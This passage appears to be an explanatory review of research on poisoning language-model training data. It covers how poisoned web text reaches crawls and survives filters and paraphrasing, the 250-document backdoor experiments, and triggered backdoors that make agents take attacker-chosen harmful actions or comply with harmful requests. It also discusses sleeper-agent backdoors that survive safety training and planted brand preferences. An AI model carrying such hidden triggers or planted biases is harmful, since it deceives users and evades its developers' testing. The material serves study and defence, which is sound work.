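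Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also checked whether text from real sites that run such programs had reached Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of these sites. Most came from Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless generated pages. Five other sites contributed nothing, one because it blocked AI crawlers and another because the crawler never visited.

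Archived pages can still be filtered out before training, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, a finished training set. They searched more than 443 million documents from two earlier crawls, which had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of the 36. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had passed 3% of the archived Nepenthes pages, which predicts about one of the 36. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that simulated filtering can give realistic numbers. The search does not test whether an outsider can post, because the developers of these programs ran the three sites themselves.

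None of the filters removed Poison Fountain's text because it was false. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 of its documents, both text and code, and found errors in 68%. Most of the text that failed broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine technical documentation broke that rule even more often. Poisoned code passed more often than poisoned text. In a pipeline for code, 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, though the researchers did not check whether any of it had reached a code dataset.

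### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Buying advertisements would otherwise look like an easier way to put text on other people's pages, because an advertiser can reach thousands of sites through one network and the owners of those sites do not approve each advertisement.

On a web page that carries advertising, the server leaves an empty slot and includes a short program. When a visitor's browser runs the program, an auction takes place and the winning advertisement fills the slot. Common Crawl saves the page without running the program, so it stores the empty slot and not the advertisement.

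Some other crawlers do run the programs. Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 of the pages with one of these, and most of the slots filled. But 76% of the advertising units were in separate frames, which browsers isolate from the rest of the page for security, so their content did not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text that no advertiser had written, either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray program code.

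The test did not cover sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content. A crawler would presumably treat those like any other article. They cost more, and the attacker has to persuade each publisher to accept them.

### What machine rewriting does to poison

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which adds another stage that poison has to survive. Graf and colleagues took poisoned pages that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. They tried four kinds of poison, with 257 to 310 pages for each.

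Poison that depended on exact characters rarely survived. Random symbols, meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, survived on 1.2% of pages, and passages that repeated an instruction word for word survived on 1.0%. The third kind put a trigger before an answer to a harmful request, and it cannot teach a backdoor without that trigger. The harmful content survived on 70% of pages, but the trigger survived on only 6.7%, and other triggers did no better.

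Plain claims that one brand was better than another survived paraphrasing on 65.3% of pages. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve a page's meaning, including any false claims. In a pipeline with this step, the chance of such a claim being included would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%, so an attacker would need about 280,000 attempts to get 250 pages included.

Rewriting therefore works best against backdoors, which are otherwise easier to plant than an untriggered bias. It may even help a plain claim by turning a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose, though Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten pages to test this.

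### Defences for crawled text

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments when extracting text from a page, or filter them separately and more strictly. This would address the weakness their estimate exposes, because a good article would no longer help a bad comment below it get into the training set. Removing every comment would be simpler but would also discard honest ones.

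A second proposal is to record where text comes from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The NSA also recommends keeping a permanent record of each item's origin, which would help a developer who discovers part of a campaign find and remove the rest. Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and flagging those with new comments. Ordinary discussions also gain new comments, so a developer would still need a way to tell them from a campaign, such as checking whether similar claims have suddenly appeared on unrelated sites.

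Website owners can act too, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating comments. WordPress runs on about 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures, so it is unclear how much each would reduce the 0.13%.

Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting a piece of web data only if it appears on many different sites, and the NSA repeats the advice in its guidance. That would stop an attacker who controls a few pages. It would do less against comment spam, which puts the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites. It could also exclude a true statement that only one careful source has published.

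## Backdoors from 250 documents: what the largest poisoning experiment showed

The figure of 250 documents comes from an experiment that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a model, and whether a larger model needs more because it also learns from more clean text. They put the poison directly into the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could get it there.

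### The design

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, to separate the effect of clean data from the effect of model size. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and training set, the researchers tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, and trained every version with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

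The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. An attacker who planted such a backdoor could put the phrase on a website, making the poisoned model useless whenever it retrieved the page. But the researchers chose gibberish mainly because it is abnormal at every stage of training, so they could test for it throughout pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be detected only after post-training has taught the model to refuse, because a base model will continue a harmful text whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

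They measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of tokens that the model considers improbable. For a text of *N* tokens to which the model gave the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger at the end and once without. The continuations without the trigger mostly had perplexities between 10 and 50. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded. The average does not show what share of the continuations turned into gibberish.

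### A count rather than a percentage

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity sharply, by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the other three. The models began to produce gibberish after training on between 110 and 190 of the 250 documents, and the smallest model was the last to start.

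The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training data, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that clean text fails to dilute the poison. The larger models saw more clean text, but they may also have learned more from each poisoned document, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Bowen and colleagues found some evidence for the second effect in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend.

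The extra runs on half and double the usual data varied the amount of clean text while keeping the model the same size. The models with 600 million parameters started producing gibberish after about the same number of poisoned documents whether they trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The models with 2 billion parameters behaved the same way. Extra clean text therefore did little to dilute the poison, at least over a fourfold range of clean text in small models, as expected from the frequency argument for a rare trigger.

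### A change of language, and poisoned fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude target because the model only has to stop making sense. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after the trigger while still writing coherent text. To save computing time, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia instead of training a model from scratch. Pythia is a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its developers had released copies from many points in its training.

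The poisoned share of the new training data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned passages predicted success much better than the share did. Timing also made no difference. Four batches made up entirely of poisoned passages were enough whether they came a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or near the end. A batch is the set of passages used for one update to the model's parameters. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 passages each, so the four contained about 4,100.

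That is far more than 250. The researchers noticed that crowding poison into a few batches wastes much of it, and they suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned text. Real poison would be thinly spread, which favours the attacker. "Near-constant" means only that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grows with the amount of clean data. That number still depends on the behaviour and the training setup.

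The fine-tuning experiments show this more clearly. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch to German. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest. But the number needed also varied with the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. It fell from 90 examples at the lowest rate they tried to 20 at sixteen times that rate. An outsider doesn't control the learning rate and usually doesn't know it.

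For these runs they fitted a formula to the success rate, with *n* as the size of the dataset and *b* as the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2 / *n*)^(0.9^*b*).

The inner exponent shrinks by a tenth with every poisoned example, which soon outweighs any increase in *n*. According to the formula, a dataset 100 times as large would require only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the figure of five should not be taken too literally.

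They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter assistant from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

Clean fine-tuning data can sometimes make a backdoor much stronger. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, 5,000 poisoned examples never made a model answer in German. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the trigger produced German 72% of the time. But clean data on unrelated tasks weakened the effect, and no amount of clean data made up for having too few poisoned examples.

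### What later training removes

All 72 models were base models rather than chatbots, since none went through post-training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, its German backdoor weakened slowly. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but with only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about why.

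The decline was roughly logarithmic in one run, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set it off. Clean training largely stopped this, while the real trigger still worked fairly often. A tester who tries similar phrases would therefore be less likely to find the backdoor.

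Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. These examples cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in Pythia, and 100 of them were enough to cut it below 30% in the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which studied models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, reported a similar result. The researchers poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and those 90 examples created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. They then trained the model on clean pairs of better and worse replies, a common later step in post-training, and the trigger no longer had any effect.

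These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that post-training removed their backdoor for harmful compliance but not their gibberish backdoor. Post-training may remove the behaviours its examples contradict, such as complying with harmful requests, and leave others mostly intact.

In 2024, however, Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family, and these survived safety training, particularly in larger models that had learned to reason in hidden text before answering. An outsider could not have planted those backdoors, because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning. But the result suggests that large models may keep a backdoor that would fade in a small one.

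### A planted action that survived post-training

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues followed a more complicated backdoor from pretraining to a finished product. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take a harmful action chosen by the attacker when a trigger was present.

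The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and had it try each one 32 times. Their headline figure is the share of requests on which at least one try produced the planted action. The table also shows the success rate for a single try and the results for a second trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | Main trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Main trigger, single try | Second trigger, at least once in 32 tries |
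|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

The 32-try figure is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs only one success against a heavily used agent, while the single-try figure is the right one for a user making one request. If every request to the smallest model had the same 0.7% chance per try, the attack would succeed at least once in 32 tries on about 20% of requests (1 − 0.993³² ≈ 0.20). The actual figure was 13.1%, so the successes were concentrated on certain requests.

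The rise with model size is steep but not precise. The three runs at 1.7 billion parameters, which differed only in random seed, ranged from 24% to 84%, while those at 4 billion ranged from 88% to 97%. All three model sizes trained on the same amounts of poisoned and clean text, so the poison was equally diluted in each.

The second trigger's poor result is surprising if rare triggers make backdoors easier to plant. The test requests may explain part of the difference. The main trigger appeared naturally in requests loosely related to the planted action, while the rare one appeared in the middle of unrelated tasks, which the model had to abandon to carry out the action.

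Post-training made the backdoor more effective in the largest model. Success with the main trigger averaged 30% after pretraining and 92% after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed at about that level through the later training on preferences and rewards. Hu and colleagues think the base model had learned the association but not yet the conversational format in which to act on it. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the finished agent. Benchmarks would not reveal it either, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

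The preference data came from the same public collection that had disabled the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. That collection is about refusing harmful requests, the behaviour that the earlier backdoor had corrupted. It is unrelated to the action that Hu and colleagues planted. The two results are therefore compatible, and both support the idea that post-training mainly removes the behaviours it contradicts.

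### Stated rules and demonstrations

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some demonstrated the planted behaviour in an example conversation, as in earlier studies. Others stated as fact, in ordinary prose, that the trigger calls for the action. All the percentages in the table are for documents that stated the rule. When the documents demonstrated the behaviour instead, the largest model's success in 32 tries fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the main trigger and from 10.5% to zero for the second.

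The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a model a pattern of response, which the many clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. They suggest that a stated rule teaches something more like a belief, which clean examples of using a computer don't correct. A simpler possibility is that what the model learned from the demonstrations didn't carry over to the developer's conversation format. An outsider can't know that format in advance, so the demonstrations used others.

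Either way, filters that look for suspicious conversations would miss the more effective poison. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed action with a trigger, and they leave open whether behaviour that cannot be reduced to a memorised string would last as well. If the result also held for opinions, it would be convenient for propagandists, since advertisers already praise products in plain sentences.

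### Can 250 documents bias any chatbot?

News coverage applied the 2025 result to ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. The Independent quoted two of the researchers, Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, who said an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. In a short summary, the Oxford members of Souly and colleagues' team wrote that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". Readers understandably took this to mean that 250 web pages can make any chatbot say anything.

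The AI Security Institute's official announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, limits the result to the models tested and states that it was published to prompt developers to protect their models. Writing 250 articles is easier than getting them into a training set. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed Wikipedia edit in 2022 had a 6.5% chance of getting into a snapshot. At that rate, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 edits to get 250 included.

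The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be almost 40 times as large. The trend held over a twentyfold range, so it may well continue, but Anthropic says it is unclear how far. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

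More recent evidence suggests that complex behaviours do need more documents. Hu and colleagues also tried their attack with 250 documents, and it never succeeded at any of the three model sizes. But their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. Their runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. In the most successful of these, the agent took the planted action on 1.4% of requests when given 32 tries at each. Their main results used a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents.

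The smaller doses also showed no clear constant. With the second trigger, 50,000 documents succeeded 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of the time in models of increasing size, each trained on more text than the last. Neither the number of documents nor their share of the training data explains why the rate rose and then fell. Each figure comes from a single run, and the main results varied widely between runs, so much of the difference may be chance.

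Fine-tuning results are similar. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a complex behaviour in 161 runs. They found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data, but the behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750.

All of these backdoors had triggers. The closest this line of work has come to bias is a 2023 experiment, cited by Souly and colleagues, in which Alexander Wan and colleagues used about 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. If the phrase were a brand name, the result would be close to an untriggered bias. But the poisoned examples were in the instruction data, where there was far less clean data to counteract them than in pretraining.

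For effects without any trigger, share seems to matter after all. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

*C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. When the amount of poison stays fixed and the clean text grows tenfold, *ε* falls to a tenth and the damage shrinks by a factor of 10^*a*. This is the dilution that Souly and colleagues did not find for a rare trigger.

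In the simplest theory, *a* is 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. A well-trained model is near a minimum of its error, where the slope is almost zero, so the error rises with the square of the distance moved. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to the large influence of rare examples in the data.

They found a general loss of quality rather than a preference for one brand, and they poisoned a larger share of the data than the backdoor studies did. But a claim about a well-known company resembles their setting more than it resembles a secret phrase, because it also has to compete with clean text. The 250-document experiment therefore cannot settle whether a few hundred documents could make a chatbot prefer Airbus to Boeing.

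## Boeing or Airbus: teaching a model to prefer one brand

Two groups have trained models from scratch on text that praises one brand over another, with no trigger, and then checked whether the preference survived post-training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that some of the preference survived. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues tried smaller doses and text that looks more like ordinary web comments. Their models learned the preference easily, but clean fine-tuning removed most of it.

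### Fifty products and fifty facts

Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and randomly picked which product in each pair to promote. They also chose 50 factual comparisons and always promoted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two answers, one for each side. The researchers put 40 of the questions in the training data with the promoted answer and kept the other 10 for testing. For example, a model that had read about Citroën's roadside assistance then had to answer new questions about Citroën and Renault.

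The poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million tokens. The number of models the researchers planned to release suggests that one model's data covered all 100 comparisons. If so, each comparison got about a million tokens. If each of the forty short questions and answers was 50 tokens long, together they would total 2,000 tokens, so the model would have seen each one about 500 times.

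The researchers wrote the poison as chat conversations in the formats of five existing chat models. They did not use the target model's own format, because an outsider would not know it. Post-training then consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

After both steps, the poisoned models favoured the promoted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues show the increase for each of their five model sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, in a bar chart without exact numbers. The chart's scale ends at 25 percentage points, so no increase was larger than that. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between model size and the strength of the bias.

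They also published one answer that the largest model wrote freely after post-training. Asked whether Texas is larger than California, the model replied that Texas is slightly smaller and gave an area for each state. Texas is much larger, and both areas were wrong. This example shows that a planted claim can reach a user along with invented supporting detail, but not how often that happens.

Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates only with their gibberish backdoor, which survived post-training even at 0.001% of tokens. They left open whether a brand preference would also survive at such low rates.

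### How the researchers scored a preference

Both groups used the same kind of test. Suppose the question is whether pilots prefer Boeing or Airbus planes. The researchers prepare two answers, one for each company, and compute the log-likelihood of each, which is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. The model prefers Boeing if the Boeing answer has the higher log-likelihood. In Graf and colleagues' version, the two answers are identical except that the brand names are swapped, so the result can't come from a difference in length or style. A score of 50% means no preference on average, and 100% means the model always prefers the attacker's brand.

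The test takes little compute and is sensitive, but it is a poor guide to what a user would read. Any particular answer of several sentences is very improbable. If the Boeing answer has a probability of three in a trillion and the Airbus answer two in a trillion, the result counts as a preference for Boeing, though a user would almost certainly see neither answer. The assistant might instead reply that both companies make excellent aircraft, and the score would be the same. When Churina and colleagues had their poisoned models write answers to even simple factual questions, typically 25–35% of the answers matched neither the true answer nor the planted one.

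*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared log-likelihoods with sampled answers as measures of brand preference in unpoisoned models. The two measures mostly agreed, but in one model the likelihoods shifted during DPO, while the sampled answers shifted only in the next stage of training.

Most customers don't ask a model to compare two named brands. They ask an open question, such as which running shoe to buy, and a brand has to come up before the model can choose it. In Parikh's study, across 102 models and 42 kinds of product, the brand that a model named first when asked for any example appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations. When the user then asked which one the model would pick, it picked that brand only 31% of the time. The models usually named Nike as a running-shoe brand, for example, but picked Brooks. A planted preference for Boeing over Airbus might have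 no effect on a question that mentions neither.

### Smaller doses, more natural text

Graf and colleagues reused three of the earlier product pairs, promoting Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. They wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair by hand, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They poisoned each model with data on only one pair.

The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations from the chat and safety parts of Dolci, a public collection. They did not run DPO or any other later training step.

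The table shows how many percentage points the poison moved the average score for the three pairs, compared with a clean model of the same size. The questions and answers in these runs were labeled "User" and "Assistant".

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
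| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The clean base models scored between 52% and 55%, so the poison had almost no existing preference to overcome. At the highest poisoning rate, every base model scored between 71% and 74%. One possible reason the scores didn't get closer to 100% is that all the poison in a run consists of the same 40 texts. At the highest rate, each text would appear about 26,000 times in the largest model's training data, and further copies give the model nothing new to learn.

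### Count or rate?

At a fixed poisoning rate of 0.001%, the effect on base models rises from 3.0 points in the smallest to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models also trained on more text, so the same rate gave them more poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues do not convert their rates into numbers of tokens, so the conversion below is calculated from their table.

A model with 65 million parameters trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, or 40 per parameter. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 260,000 of those tokens were poisoned, and the score moved by 9.5 points. A model with 709 million parameters trained on about 28.4 billion tokens. At a rate of 0.001%, about 284,000 were poisoned, and the score moved by 11.1 points. The number of poisoned tokens and the shift in score were nearly the same for both models, although the smaller model's poisoning rate was ten times as high.

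The results contain four such matches:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 65 million at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | 150 million at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion at 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 2.6 million and 2.8 million | 65 million at 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million at 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 6.0 million and 5.2 million | 150 million at 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion at 0.01%: +18.7 |

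The count predicts the effect on the base model much better than the rate does. But the last two rows are weak evidence for this, because the effect levels off at 18 to 21 points once a model of any size has seen about 2.6 million poisoned tokens. In the second row, the larger model shifted by almost 5 points less, and its slightly smaller number of poisoned tokens probably explains only part of the difference, so clean text may dilute the poison somewhat. Model size and the amount of clean text also rose together in these runs, so larger models might learn more from each poisoned token, which would hide the dilution. Souly and colleagues checked for this in their backdoor experiment, but nobody has published the same check for a brand preference.

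It is surprising that the count matters at all here, since a larger corpus contains more competing text about Boeing and Airbus. The format of the test may explain it. Graf and colleagues questioned each base model in the same format as its poison, with a direct question about two brands and an answer that picks one. The web has a lot of text about aircraft but probably much less in that format, so the form of the question may have worked a little like a trigger.

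If the count does matter more than the rate, an attack on a base model would take fewer comments than the rates imply. The 284,000 tokens correspond to about 5,700 short comments. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 4% of comments posted on pages that accept them would pass extraction and filtering, so an attacker would have to post roughly 140,000. At the 0.001% rate, a corpus of a trillion tokens would require about five million posted comments. The lower figure assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the 52 billion tokens used to train the largest of these models.

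### What remains after fine-tuning

The effect is much smaller in fine-tuned models, which are the ones users talk to. At the 0.1% rate, the shift in the model with 1.3 billion parameters fell from 19.0 points to 2.6 after fine-tuning, so the model kept about 14% of the effect. The smallest model kept 40%, the next two kept 28% and 25%, and the model with 709 million parameters kept only 4%.

Raising the poisoning rate a hundredfold had little effect on the largest model's shift after fine-tuning, which was 2.3 points at the lowest rate, 3.3 at the middle rate and 2.6 at the highest. The number of poisoned tokens no longer predicted the shift either. Of the two models that had each seen a little under 300,000 poisoned tokens, one kept a shift of 5.5 points and the other 1.5.

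A shift of 2.6 points is also hard to distinguish from chance. With 20 test questions for each of three brand pairs, it equals one or two of 60 answers switching brands. The published scores don't match whole numbers of answers out of 60, so they may average something finer, such as probabilities. The table gives no margins of error. Still, all 15 fine-tuned results lean towards the attacker's brand. They are not independent, because the three results for each model size share one clean model as their baseline, but they suggest that a small preference remains.

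Fine-tuning does not generally erase brand preferences. Parikh gave three openly published models a choice between the brand that most models name first and the one that most models recommend. The base models had a 54–63% chance of choosing the recommended brand, compared with 52–58% after supervised fine-tuning. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of models' attitudes to politicians, countries and companies, found an average bias of 0.432 in base models and 0.346 in fine-tuned ones, which is only a fifth lower. The preferences that a model picks up from the web thus seem to survive fine-tuning better than the one that Graf and colleagues planted. A likely reason is that many kinds of text support them, while the planted preference rested on 40 short passages.

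DPO, the next stage of training, may matter more than SFT. In Parikh's three models, it raised the chance of choosing the recommended brand by 24, 11 and 16 points, all larger than the preference that Graf and colleagues had left. Yet the DPO data hardly mentioned brands. Parikh searched one collection of 260,000 pairs of answers for recommendations and found the relevant brand in the better answer three times and in the worse answer once. Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the other language models that judge which answer is better. In one case, with GPT-4o as the judge, DPO moved the trained model about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends.

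DPO might therefore strengthen a planted preference for a specialist brand and weaken one for the market leader. Neither group tested this. Zhang and colleagues applied DPO and their planted bias survived it, but they used older preference data.

A much larger experiment shows that a bias planted without a trigger can survive all of post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, plus about 1% more from synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems in these documents acted safely in one version and harmfully in another, for instance by deceiving people or seeking power.

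The researchers then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action. The base model trained without synthetic documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on stories of safe behaviour. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

The harmful documents had a smaller effect, and it did not last. They raised the base model's rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model made fewer harmful choices than the one trained without synthetic documents. The bias that lasted was the one that post-training also encourages. It also had an average of about 2,800 documents for each test question, at ten times the highest rate that Graf and colleagues used. A company that wants customers cannot count on either advantage.

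### What the poisoned text had to do

The preference would be useful only if it applied to questions that were not in the poison. Graf and colleagues gave a different reason for the preference in each text, such as safety, cost, comfort or innovation, and tested the models on other questions about the same brands. The base models showed the preference on these questions too. But the researchers did not compare varied reasons with a single repeated one, so it is unclear how much the variety contributed.

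Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each question, in many forms, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Their most successful model did as well on a second set of questions, for which they had written no documents, as it did on the first. Here too, the variety of the documents is a plausible explanation, but they did not test its effect separately.

The text also had to resemble the way people ask questions. Graf and colleagues compared the labels "User" and "Assistant" with the shorter "Q:" and "A:", and with no labels. Labels that imitate a chatbot are easy to filter out, but a question followed by an answer looks like part of any discussion page. The format made little difference in the base models, where all three produced shifts of 17 to 21 points at the 0.1% rate. The table shows how much of the shift remained after fine-tuning.

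| Parameters | "User" and "Assistant" | "Q:" and "A:" | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

An attacker who wanted to avoid filters would choose the unlabelled text. It worked best in the two smallest models and had no effect in the two largest, which most resemble real products.

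Neither group tested whether ordinary statements, such as a paragraph in a review, could teach a brand preference. Even the unlabelled passages consisted of a question and its answer. Hu and colleagues found that, for their triggered action, plainly stated rules survived post-training far better than example conversations. If the same is true of brands, these experiments understate the risk. Developers who rewrite web pages before training may also change the form of the poison. In Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test, about two-thirds of the pages kept the claim about the brands, but only 34.3% kept it in question-and-answer form.

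Finally, the poison had to outweigh existing text, and neither group measured how much text about each brand their corpora already contained. When Churina and colleagues continued training finished models on false facts, concrete and common facts shifted most, and specialised ones were more stable. However, their additional training data contained no ordinary web text to repeat the true version.

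The style of the text may matter as well as the amount. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on conflicting biographies of each. When two biographies disagreed, the model favoured newspaper style over social-media style 60.7% of the time, and correct spelling over misspelling 59.5% of the time. When the biographies carried invented source names, the model learned to favour the source whose claims matched more of the other text. A casual comment that contradicts most of what a model reads is therefore at a disadvantage in both style and content, though the effect of style was modest.

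### Why the preference faded as models grew

Triggered attacks tend to work better in larger models. Alexander Wan and colleagues trained models on 100 poisoned examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), and a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the planted errors as one with 770 million. Hu and colleagues' triggered action also succeeded far more often in their largest model than in their smallest. The brand preference was weaker in larger models, but only after fine-tuning. In the base models, it was about equally strong at every size, or stronger in the larger ones when the poisoning rate was low.

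This rules out the simplest explanation, that larger models learn too much from honest text about Boeing and Airbus for the poison to affect them, because the brand preference would then already be weaker in the large base models. Li and colleagues found that larger models more strongly prefer newspaper style to social media style. That could explain why the brand preference fades only if fine-tuning makes a model rely more on its formal sources, which they did not study.

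Post-training also doesn't seem to contradict the planted claim directly, the way safety training contradicts a backdoor for harmful requests. Parikh searched the collection that Graf and colleagues used for fine-tuning and found almost no brand recommendations. But a more general lesson might have the same effect as a direct contradiction. If the example answers teach a model to treat both sides of a comparison fairly, the two prepared answers could become about equally probable even if none of the examples are about aircraft.

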